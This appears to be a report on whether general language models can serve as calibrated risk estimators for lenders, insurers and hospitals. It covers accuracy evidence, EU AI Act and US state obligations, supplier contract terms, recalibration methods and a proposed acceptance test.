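A newer version of a model does not always give better probabilities. Li and colleagues compared versions on the same recent questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Its Brier score was 0.009 higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They found no clear difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Size mattered more among weaker models, where the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 clearly beat the 7-billion-parameter version.

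A model's average score can change little between versions while its score on one topic changes much more. On 34 questions about geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. Some of that difference is probably luck, since there were so few questions, but a bank that uses a model for one narrow type of loan is exposed to this kind of change.

Li and colleagues compared versions that the supplier had announced under separate names. If a supplier changes a model without changing its name, the buyer may not find out unless it reruns a fixed set of cases and sees that the estimates have changed. Suppliers also retire old versions, and then nobody can repeat the published tests.

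### Answers the model has already seen

Tests on past cases can overstate a language model's accuracy, because its training text may contain the outcomes. The LendingClub loans, for example, are in a public dataset. AlMarri and colleagues removed dates and addresses, and argue that the model is unlikely to have been trained on the loans in the format they used. But even if the model memorized no individual loan, its training text may have described how such loans performed.

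Web searches can also leak information when a system is tested on questions that have already been resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on such questions, against the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found that 1.65% of the search results leaked information from after the forecast date. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that no claim of parity it examined had ruled out leaks or statistical noise. ForecastBench largely avoids leaks by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

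Li and colleagues compared questions resolved before 2025 with questions resolved from June 30, 2025, which they treated as unseen by the models. The Claude models did no better on the older questions overall, so they were not simply recalling answers. Questions about prominent events were a partial exception, since they were relatively easy when the events were old enough to be in the training data and relatively hard when the events were new. But Li and colleagues list January 2026 as the training cutoff of Sonnet 4.6, so that model may have seen the answers to some of the "unseen" questions, yet it did not beat its predecessor.

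A lender or hospital can reduce this problem by testing a model on its own recent cases, which are private and too new to be in the training text.

### Missing token probabilities

Much of the research relies on token probabilities, but buyers often cannot get them. *From Many to Meaningful* (2026), a study of screening for kidney disease, chose its four models partly because they return token probabilities, and notes that many language models do not do so consistently. Ren and colleagues also used only models that return them. As a result, researchers have tested small open models more thoroughly than the commercial ones that a bank or hospital is likely to buy.

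In the census test, tuned models often did better when their stated probabilities were used. But models, like people, tend to write round numbers. If a model answers "5%" for thousands of applicants, the lender cannot rank those applicants against one another.

### Why sampling cannot resolve rare risks

Another way to get a probability from text alone is to ask the model many times what will happen and count the answers. If the borrower defaults in eight of 100 answers, the estimate is 8%. This works tolerably well for common outcomes. With 100 answers, the standard error is about two percentage points when the true probability is 5%.

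It fails for rare ones. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, give the example of an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. With 100 samples, the lowest estimate above zero is 1%, which is already 100 times the average risk. Now take a patient whose risk is ten times the average, or one in 1,000. The chance that the outcome appears in at least one of n samples is

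1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

So more than 90% of the time this patient gets an estimate of zero, the same as nearly everyone else. The hospital would need roughly 100,000 samples for each patient to estimate a risk of one in 1,000 to within about 10% of its value.

Solo and colleagues work with models trained on patient records, which write out a possible future as a series of medical events. Their remedy is to use the weight that the model gives the outcome at each step, even if the outcome never occurs in that simulated future. One of their two methods, SCOPE, adds up these weights. The other, REACH, prevents the outcome from occurring in the simulation and calculates

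1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ are the weights the outcome would have had at each step. If a simulated future has three steps with weights of 0.02%, 0.05% and 0.03%, both methods give about 0.10%, while counting would give zero. The final estimate is the average over several simulated futures. In tests on 11 clinical outcomes, the two methods matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary samples with typically about a third of the computation, and with less than an eightieth for the rarest outcomes.

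Both methods require token probabilities, so a hospital whose supplier returns only text cannot use them. Nor can an insurer that wants to estimate a loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance. Both methods also estimate only the model's own probability, so if the model has the base rate wrong, they will reproduce that error more precisely.

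## Who answers for a general model used as an estimator, and what should the contract say?

Suppose a lender in the EU sends each consumer loan application to a general language model, asks for the chance of default within twelve months and refuses any applicant whose estimate is above 10%. Under the EU's AI Act, the lender may have to meet most of the duties of a manufacturer, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it.

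The act separates providers from deployers. A provider puts an AI system on the market, or into use, under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the provider has to test and document it, declare that it complies with the act, and monitor it afterwards. A deployer uses the system in its work and mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, supervise the system and keep its records.

### Which estimates are high-risk?

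Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) define a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to pay. The result can be a number, a ranking or a label, so both "12%" and "this applicant looks risky" count.

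| What the system estimates | Status under the act and the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| A consumer's chance of default, for a loan decision | High-risk |
| The interest rate alone, using a separate credit assessment | Not high-risk as credit scoring |
| The chance that an existing borrower will fall behind, for internal monitoring | Not high-risk as credit scoring |
| A person's risk, for life or health insurance | High-risk |
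| The chance of a claim on a home or car policy | Not listed |
| The priority of emergency patients | High-risk |
| A patient's risk, in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk, as a regulated product |
| The chance that a savings plan reaches its goal | Not listed |

A lender has a weak case against high-risk classification if it claims to use the default probability only to set interest rates, because the estimate itself assesses creditworthiness and the Commission treats a system that combines the two functions as high-risk. Loans for travel or leisure fall outside the high-risk category, but the provider has to show that it intends the system only for such loans. Loans to companies are also outside it, because the category covers only natural persons.

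The Commission interprets the insurance category broadly, including private long-term care insurance, insurance that repays a loan if the borrower dies, and personal pension products that can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* points out that the fraud detection exception for credit scoring does not extend to life and health insurance.

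The act also exempts some systems that only prepare a decision. In one of the Commission's examples, software summarizes medical reports for an official who must still read the relevant parts before deciding on a benefit. The exemption might similarly cover a lender that uses a language model to find income figures in bank statements. It would not cover estimating default probabilities, because the act never exempts systems that profile people. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* explains that even exempt systems must be entered in an EU register.

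### What the duties mean for this lender

The act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant to the intended purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The lender can show this for several thousand of its own past loans, but not for the model's training text. For systems developed without training a model, only the test data must meet this standard. It is unclear whether this lighter rule applies when the lender only wrote a prompt but the model's maker trained the model. If it does not, hardly any general language model could qualify for credit scoring.

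The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number or measure. The provider must document the accuracy it expects overall and for particular groups of people. A lender could probably comply on paper by reporting only an AUC, but it should also report calibration. Performance must also stay consistent over the system's lifetime, which is hard to promise if the supplier can change the model.

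High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a twelve-month default probability. Until the lender knows whether the borrower repaid, it should keep each application, the exact prompt, the model version and settings, every answer, the final estimate and the decision. If it averages 16 answers per applicant, it should keep all 16, because their spread shows how close the decision was.

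To allow human oversight, the provider has to design the system so that staff can understand its limits, notice when they rely on it too much, and override it. A screen that shows only "12%" does not help a loan officer do this. It would help to show the range of the model's repeated answers and the default rate among past applicants with similar estimates.

The provider of a credit system assesses its own compliance, with no outside inspector. Banks can meet some of the duties through the governance rules they already follow. A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

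### Who becomes the provider?

Under the amended text of the act in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a general system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The company that first sold the system is then no longer the provider of that particular system. This rule probably applies if the lender asks a ready-made chatbot for default probabilities. If the lender instead builds its own scoring software around a model it reaches through a programming interface, it has created a new system and is its provider from the start.

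The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains a potentially important exception. If a maker presents a general system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines would treat the system as intended for those uses too, and therefore as already high-risk. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service would not prevent this if the maker's examples or marketing promote that use. For instance, a supplier might forbid credit scoring in its terms but publish a customer story about a bank that uses its chatbot to assess borrowers.

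| How the maker presents the general system | Likely provider | What the maker owes the lender |
|---|---|---|
| As suitable for credit decisions, or for everything without consistent limits | The maker | Everything a provider owes a deployer, including instructions and stated accuracy |
| For other uses, without clearly forbidding conversion to a high-risk one | The lender | Documentation, known limitations and access for testing |
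| As clearly not for high-risk uses, in all its materials | The lender | Nothing under this part of Article 25 |

In the last case the lender would also be breaking its contract.

*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports business groups' objection that this reading could pull general-purpose AI into the high-risk category. Taken literally, it would cover almost any chatbot whose maker did not explicitly exclude credit scoring. Makers would probably respond by excluding more uses, which would leave lenders with all the duties and less help. MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* raises a harder case, in which a supplier generally bans a high-risk use but allows it for a few valuable clients. It is unclear whether that would make the whole product high-risk or only those clients' versions.

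*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law article, divides duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In lending, the lender and the model's maker each have some of the control and some of the capability. The lender chooses the prompt and the threshold, and only it has the loan outcomes, so it is better placed to test calibration. The maker decides when the model changes and knows what was in the training text. Making the lender answer for the estimate is therefore reasonable only if the maker must disclose what the lender cannot find out on its own.

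### What the suppliers' policies allow

None of the three largest American suppliers simply forbids the use of its models in credit decisions.

| Supplier and policy | Credit and insurance | Medicine and financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies of October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes decisions without human review | No tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional |
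| Anthropic, usage policy of September 2025 | A qualified professional must review the output, and the firm must disclose that it uses AI | The same conditions |
| Google, generative AI policy of December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision | The same rule; terms for its developer interface also bar clinical use |

Anthropic applies its conditions only where the output reaches consumers. It lists loan approvals and creditworthiness among the covered uses, but the conditions may not apply to an estimate that only a loan officer sees. OpenAI's terms for individual users, which are stricter than its usage policies, bar them from using output about a person to make credit, insurance, medical and similar decisions about that person. A loan officer who uses output from a personal ChatGPT account to decide on an application therefore breaks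 a rule that the bank's business contract may not contain.

A policy that allows credit decisions with human review is hard to read as clearly forbidding anyone to turn the system into a high-risk one. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, a maker with such a policy might itself be a provider of a high-risk system. The maker's marketing would also count. Anthropic, for example, has sold a version of Claude for financial firms since 2025, so its status would depend largely on whether its marketing examples include assessing borrowers.

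Suppliers can change these policies at short notice. The lender should attach the current version to its contract and get written confirmation that it covers the planned use.

### What the maker must supply

The 2026 amendment made the maker's duties under Article 25 more specific. If a lender becomes the provider and the maker has not clearly ruled out high-risk use, the maker must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the lender about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing and validation. The lender is not entitled to trade secrets.

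When the lender builds its own system around a model, a different paragraph requires the lender and the supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is free to download.

Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had a separate duty to describe each model's capabilities, limitations and training data to companies that build on it. This description covers the model in general and does not include the default rate among a lender's borrowers who were given a 10% estimate.

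Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes what suppliers might share for each duty. For accuracy, this includes average performance, how it varies between uses and over time, what might make it worse, and how the supplier measured it. For data, it includes the general content, quality checks and the results of bias tests. Suppliers would announce updates unprompted, because customers cannot ask about changes they do not know of. They would provide other information on request, but only if it is necessary for a specific duty. The lender could therefore ask whether anyone has tested the model on loan defaults, but probably could not demand the whole training text.

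Schnurr notes that a company that uses a model through a programming interface typically cannot see the supplier's logs. If the model's answers to the same credit application change, the lender may not be able to tell why from its own records.

Many lenders buy access through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's maker. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and each would collect what it needs from its own suppliers. This is more practical than having a lender negotiate with every company in the chain. The proposal also suits the suppliers, and Microsoft and Apple were among the companies that supported the paper's series. Schnurr concedes that Article 25 hardly addresses the duties between companies further up the chain. A lender that buys through a cloud company should therefore make that company promise to obtain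 the maker's documentation.

If a wrong estimate harms someone, the EU's new Product Liability Directive may also apply. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It covers property damage, loss of data and injury, including injury to a patient because a defective risk score was too low. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as an applicant's loss from being wrongly refused a loan.

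### Dates, standards and guidelines

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, dates from July 8, 2026, and the EU published it on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit and insurance, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when technical standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers chose fixed dates so that companies could plan, and the duties will therefore start even if the standards are late.

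Orrick adds that a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A lender that rushed to start in November 2027 would gain little time if switching to a new model version counts as a substantial modification, because suppliers often retire versions after a year or two. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on this question.

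Companies that follow a harmonized standard (one the EU has officially recognized) are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Commission asked for these standards in 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had delivered only one standard by October 2026. That standard is EN 18286:2026, which has applied since October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers the provider's internal procedures, so a lender could follow it carefully and still use a badly calibrated model. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists the logging standard for publication in May 2027.

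The guidelines are also late. The Commission was supposed to publish them by February 2, 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It released the draft on May 19 and closed its consultation in July, but no final version appears to be out yet. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which matter more to this lender.

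### Colorado and California

No US federal law assigns these roles, although Regulation B applies to lenders regardless of the tool they use. State laws on automated decisions add some duties.

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect with a much narrower act. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists the dropped requirements, including compulsory risk management programs, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The remaining requirements are mostly about informing people. The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

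The act covers technology whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Its main duties apply if the output materially influences a decision on matters such as lending, insurance or health care, so a default probability that leads to a loan refusal would clearly qualify. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists underwriting, pricing and claims decisions. Unlike the EU's act, it does not limit them to life and health insurance, so an estimate for a home insurer could count too.

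Colorado's amended AI law requires developers to give deployers information about the system. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong data about themselves and, in some cases, have a person review the decision, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. Holland & Knight (2026) mention special accommodations for creditors and insurers, which must already send notices under other laws.

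In August Colorado proposed rules to fill in the details. Byte Back (2026) reports that the rules would extend duties to "midstream developers", which presumably include a software company that turns a general model into a loan-scoring product. They would also specify when AI materially influences a decision and what makes human review meaningful. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26. The rules do not appear to be final, with less than a month to go.

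California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. They must tell people in advance that they use it, explain on request how it affected the decision, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a person. The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a lender's use of an estimate if a loan officer understands it, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently. The same estimate could still meet Colorado's test of materially influencing the decision.

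California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that financial firms collect under federal law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers data sets that California exempts, and says the Colorado rules are therefore likely to influence AI policy more widely. A lender operating in both states would do well to design its notices and reviews for Colorado.

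### Standards for purchasing

Public bodies have written most of the standards for buying AI, though private buyers can borrow from them.

IEEE, an association of engineers, published IEEE 3119-2025 for government purchases of AI and automated decision systems. It describes a process for defining the problem, evaluating the supplier and the product, and negotiating and monitoring the contract. The first step would help this lender most, because the lender would have to explain why it needs a language model when a scorecard fitted to its own loans might do better. The standard does not set an accuracy requirement for the product.

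In the EU, a group of public buyers and experts supported by the Commission updated its model clauses for AI contracts in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, the supplier promises to meet the act's requirements on data, records, oversight and accuracy, and the buyer gets audit rights. Liability, payment and intellectual property are left to the main contract. The clauses suit a company that builds a credit scoring system for a customer. The maker of a general model serves millions of customers on standard terms and is unlikely to promise that its training data represent one lender's borrowers. Article 25 also lets the AI Office recommend voluntary terms for contracts between high-risk providers and their suppliers, which would fit this lender's situation better.

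The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI to federal agencies in April 2025. One, on purchasing, tells agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier, keep testing the product during the contract, and bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. The other, on use, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. High-impact AI includes systems used in decisions about credit and insurance. A third memorandum, from December 2025, covers language models. It requires suppliers to commit to truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and asks them to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete. Acknowledging uncertainty resembles calibration, but the memorandum does not call for measuring calibration.

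### Terms for an estimator

None of these documents was written for a general model that supplies probabilities. The lender needs eight contract terms. The last column is based on the standard terms and technical documentation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025.

| Term | What the lender should ask for | What the suppliers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | A named version whose behavior the supplier will not change | Dated or numbered versions from all three, until retirement |
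| Notice of change | Several months' warning of changes to the model, its filters or its default settings | Anthropic promised at least 60 days before retiring a public model; the others published retirement dates |
| Token probabilities | The weights on the possible answers, for as long as the version is on sale | OpenAI and Google for some models; not Anthropic |
| Test rights | Permission to test freely and show the results to supervisors | Customers could run their own tests, but had no general right to inspect training data |
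| Logs | Request numbers, version records and help with unexplained changes | Limited storage on the supplier's side, so customers had to keep their own records |
| Outcome data | No training on the lender's applications or loan results | No training on paying business customers' data by default |
| Liability | Compensation if the supplier breaks the terms above | Services sold largely "as is", with damages usually capped at about a year's fees |
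| Exit | Continued access to the old version while the lender changes over | No copy of the model to keep |

A fixed model version is the most important of these terms, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The term should also cover the filters around the model. A stricter filter might block estimates for applicants who mention an illness or a criminal conviction, and the lender would then need another way to assess them.

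If staff are ready, a lender can rerun past applications on a new version, fit a new recalibration equation and ask a committee to approve it within sixty days. That is far too little time to see whether new borrowers repay. The lender should not rely on announcements alone, and can rerun a fixed set of old applications every week to check for changes.

The lender may also want a right to cancel if the model fails an acceptance test. The test's tolerance needs to allow for chance variation. Suppose the test uses 4,000 loans on which the recalibrated estimates imply 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, chance alone typically moves the actual number by about 14, or 7%. With a tolerance of only 10%, a perfectly calibrated model would fail about one time in seven. A tolerance of 14% would reduce this to about one time in 25.

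The term on outcome data protects the lender's tests as well as its borrowers. If the supplier trained its next model on the lender's past applications and their results, the lender could no longer use those loans to test that model. Some suppliers also forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing AI models. A recalibration equation is hardly a competing model, but the lender should ask the supplier to confirm in writing that it is allowed.

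The liability cap would leave the lender with little compensation. Suppose it requests 16 answers per applicant at half a cent each, for 50,000 applicants a year. It pays $4,000 a year, which is also the cap. If an unannounced change leads it to approve 1,000 people at an estimated default risk of 5% when their actual rate is 12%, it loses the $20,000 calculated in the first example, five times the cap. It would first have to prove that the supplier broke a promise, and under standard terms suppliers don't promise accurate estimates. Suppliers do commonly protect business customers against copyright claims, but that protection doesn't cover losses on bad loans.

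Colorado's new act voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decision technology, as Holland & Knight point out. The contract therefore cannot make either the lender or the supplier pay for the other's discrimination.

A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small lender usually has to accept the standard ones. One alternative is to download an open model and run it on its own computers. The lender would then have a fixed version, token probabilities and complete logs, and wouldn't have to switch models because a supplier retired one. The best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, but that may not matter much for a task where fitted models with a few dozen inputs often do better than either. The lender would need staff who can run the model, and it would have no supplier to call when something went wrong.

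The lender can instead buy from a specialist that sells a credit scoring product built on a general model. Under the AI Act, a specialist that sells the product under its own name is the provider and the lender is a deployer. The lender can then ask the specialist for calibration results on borrowers like its own. Because the specialist buys far more from the model's maker than the lender would, it has a better chance of getting the maker to lock the version. The lender still decides whom to refuse and still has to check the estimates against its own loans.

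## How should existing requirements extend to general language models?

Bankers, regulators and researchers have suggested four ways to treat a probability from a general language model. A firm could test it like any other probability estimate. Supervisors could apply lighter rules while the technology changes. A firm could use the language model to read documents or draft a scoring rule, and calculate the probability with a fitted model. Or a firm could use the language model's probability after correcting it with local outcomes.

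### The same tests for every probability

Most US banks never validated Microsoft's Copilot assistant under the 2011 guidance, because they classified it as a productivity tool rather than a model. The Risk.net article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* names two exceptions, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, which validated such software by default. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, wants every bank to do so. Under Sharma's framework, banks would classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before use. Sharma says the proposal is based on testing, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked.

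Harker, who was president of the Philadelphia Fed until 2025, takes a similar view of examiners' existing tools. Outside banking, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes tests for language models in healthcare software and describes the tests as "conceptually aligned" with banks' rules on independent validation, stress testing and documentation.

The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model," meaning the general model underneath products like Copilot. Such a model has countless uses and may answer the same question differently each time. Sharma agrees that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense and that no validation can be exhaustive, and would therefore add human review and a library of approved prompts.

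That difficulty matters less for a default probability, because the lender has to validate only one prompt that produces one number for one kind of loan, not everything the model can do. An approved prompt helps because it turns an open-ended chatbot into a fixed procedure. Human review, which Sharma considers the most important control, helps less. A loan officer can spot an invented fact in a summary by checking the file, but can't tell from the file that an estimate of 9% should have been 13%.

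### Lighter rules while the technology changes

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, asked regulators to narrow the 2011 guidance. It argued that the guidance suited deterministic models and caused delays when banks applied it to generative AI, according to PYMNTS. In a May speech, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve called for adaptable guidance and said regulators should assess whether the current version is "fit for the future" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The federal agencies had excluded generative AI from their new guidance before her speech.

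An opinion article in American Banker gives a fuller argument for flexibility. A bank can validate a traditional credit model before using it because the model's behavior can be understood in advance. The article calls this "nearly impossible" for language models, because suppliers update them continuously and users keep finding new applications for them. It also points to the risk of going without a model. A bank that delays its defensive AI until validation is complete may be less safe, because attackers can strike in the meantime.

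According to another opinion article in American Banker, the old framework did fit language models badly, but regulators should not have removed it without replacing it. Supporters of flexibility can answer that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Supervisors also let industry practice mature before writing the 2011 guidance, as Risk.net points out. Meanwhile, the OCC (2026) has told its examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow.

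The case for flexibility is much stronger for cyber defense than for lending. A bank under attack may lose something every week it waits, while a lender that waits can keep using its scorecard. Whether a model is continuously updated also depends partly on the contract, since a lender can insist on a fixed version. If the supplier refuses, the lender has a good reason not to use the model's probabilities. Lighter rules make sense for drafting emails, where staff can correct most errors before they do harm.

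### Leaving the number to a fitted model

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes a system for children with suspected appendicitis. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the notes and fills in up to 36 facts, such as temperature, blood results and ultrasound findings. Ordinary software then checks the values. For example, it treats a temperature outside 35 to 42°C as missing. A fitted XGBoost model calculates the probability of appendicitis, and the language model writes a summary for the doctor.

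The researchers fitted XGBoost to data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany. They tested the whole system on 202 other children from that hospital and 301 from Düsseldorf. They also asked several language models for a yes-or-no diagnosis from the same notes.

| System | Regensburg: missed cases (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed cases (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
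|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model plus XGBoost | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |

The hybrid, which used Llama to read its notes, missed far fewer cases than Llama did alone. In Düsseldorf, it missed 63 fewer cases than GPT-5.5 and raised 33 more false alarms, a trade-off most doctors would presumably accept. But the language models gave only yes-or-no answers, each at a single threshold. The test does not show how good their probabilities would have been, or how many cases they would have caught at a lower threshold.

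Bateni and Abdolali also swapped the two halves of each note without changing the facts. In Regensburg, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and the hybrid's from 85% to 81%. In Düsseldorf, the swap raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 71% to 80%, above the hybrid's 76%, but GPT-5.5 still missed 41 cases while the hybrid missed 17. An estimator is hard to rely on if reordering a note can move its accuracy by about ten points in either direction.

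A fitted model did not guarantee calibrated probabilities. The hybrid had an AUC of 0.98 in Regensburg, but its calibration error was 0.17. In Düsseldorf, the AUC was 0.80 and the calibration slope was 0.51, so the estimates were much too extreme. Recalibration reduced the calibration errors to 0.04 and 0.03, but the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients, which makes it look better than it would on new patients.

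The design is promising, but there are three other reasons a hospital should not expect these numbers from it. First, the notes were synthetic. Llama wrote them from hospital tables and then read them itself, and real notes contain abbreviations and typing errors. Second, the 36 facts include length of stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. Third, the hybrid's Düsseldorf results are identical to those the paper gives for LightGBM, a different fitted model that worked from the original tables, so one set may be a copying error.

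A language model can also help to write a scoring rule and then play no part in using it. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, have a language model propose simple yes-or-no rules, which ordinary software tests on patient data. The software discards rules that predict poorly or duplicate others and assembles the rest into a short checklist, with one point for each rule. One checklist estimates the risk of death in people with cystic fibrosis:

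- Lung function has fallen at least 15% from its best in five years.
- Lung function is at or below 50% of the predicted value.
- Lung function is at or below 30% of the predicted value.
- The patient has had intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

Two points mean high risk. Anyone with lung function at or below 30% also meets the 50% rule, so very poor lung function alone is enough. Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists outperformed those from existing score-generation methods. On two further tasks with external validation, they ranked patients better than established guideline scores did.

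A doctor can apply the checklist by hand, and a new version of the language model cannot change it. But the checklist produces a risk score, so a hospital that needs a probability must still measure how often patients with zero, one or two points die.

The main weakness of hybrid designs is that the fitted model uses only the facts on its list. If a loan file mentions that the applicant's employer is about to close, that will not affect the score unless the scorecard has a field for it. The lender can add a field once it has enough cases to test whether the fact predicts default. Reading errors are also a problem. The appendicitis system's checks would catch a temperature of 60°C but not 37.9°C misread as 38.9°C. Staff would have to check a sample of the extracted facts against the notes to catch errors like the second.

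### Correcting the language model's own number

Several researchers have found that a correction with two numbers removes much of the calibration error. The usual method, Platt scaling, is the recalibration equation with an intercept and a slope. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies it to seven models' forecasts. It lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without special training, and by at most 0.007 for the three trained models, which had less to correct. No model's AUC changed by more than 0.003.

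*Pinocchio* (2026) fits its corrections with as few as 100 labelled cases. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 on subjects its method had not been trained on. However, those are probabilities that a model's answer is right, not that a borrower will default. A closer parallel is *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens people for the risk of developing diabetes within a year. Its raw estimates averaged 21.3%, but only 6.0% of people developed the disease. Platt scaling lowered the average estimate to 6.0%.

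More flexible corrections can make estimates worse. Isotonic regression fits a step function to the data, requiring only that a higher stated probability never receives a lower corrected one. If the ten applicants with the highest estimates all defaulted, it would give the next applicant with an estimate that high a 100% chance of default. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compares corrections for fitted XGBoost models on 15 datasets. It finds risky overconfidence on six datasets without correction, three after Platt scaling and 11 after isotonic regression.

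A firm that can change the model itself can also train it on outcomes. Wang and colleagues trained a medical language model with a method that pulls each patient's estimate toward the outcome rate among similar patients. For deaths within 30 days, the Brier score fell from 0.064 with ordinary training to 0.038, and the AUC rose slightly, from 0.881 to 0.890. The ordinary training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which tends to inflate estimates, so simple recalibration might have achieved part of this gain. Customers who use a commercial model through an interface usually cannot retrain it this way.

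Recalibration needs local outcomes, and a buyer that has them could fit its own model instead. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* does not consider its correction deployable for this reason. Lenders and hospitals do have outcomes, though, and recalibration estimates only two numbers, which takes far fewer cases than fitting a model with dozens of inputs. A lender with a few hundred loans in a new market might therefore do better with a corrected language model, but that advantage probably disappears with several thousand loans.

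Applying the same correction to everyone also cannot remove a gap between ethnic groups like the one in the census test, and correcting each group separately would treat applicants differently because of their ethnicity.

### An acceptance test

No regulator appears to have published an acceptance test for a language model used as an estimator. The test below is original to this report and combines the requirements for banks, insurers and hospitals with the evidence on language models. Its limits are illustrative, and each buyer would have to set its own.

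The buyer is the same lender as before. It gains $100 on a repaid loan, loses $900 on a default and refuses any applicant whose estimated probability of default is above 10%. It has 4,000 past applications with known outcomes, and 8% of the borrowers defaulted.

| Step | What the lender does | Reason to reject or restrict the model |
|---|---|---|
| Define the model | Records the version, prompt, settings and post-processing together | The supplier will not fix the version |
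| Choose the cases | Fits the correction on the older 2,000 loans and tests it on the newer 2,000 | The model may have seen the outcomes in training |
| Compare | Runs a simple fitted model on the same cases | The simple model does as well |
| Vary the question | Rewords, reorders and repeats 200 applications | More than 2% of decisions change |
| Price the errors | Calculates the cost of a plausible error near the threshold | The lender could not bear the loss |
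| Run silently | Produces live estimates for three months without showing them to staff | Live results differ from the test |
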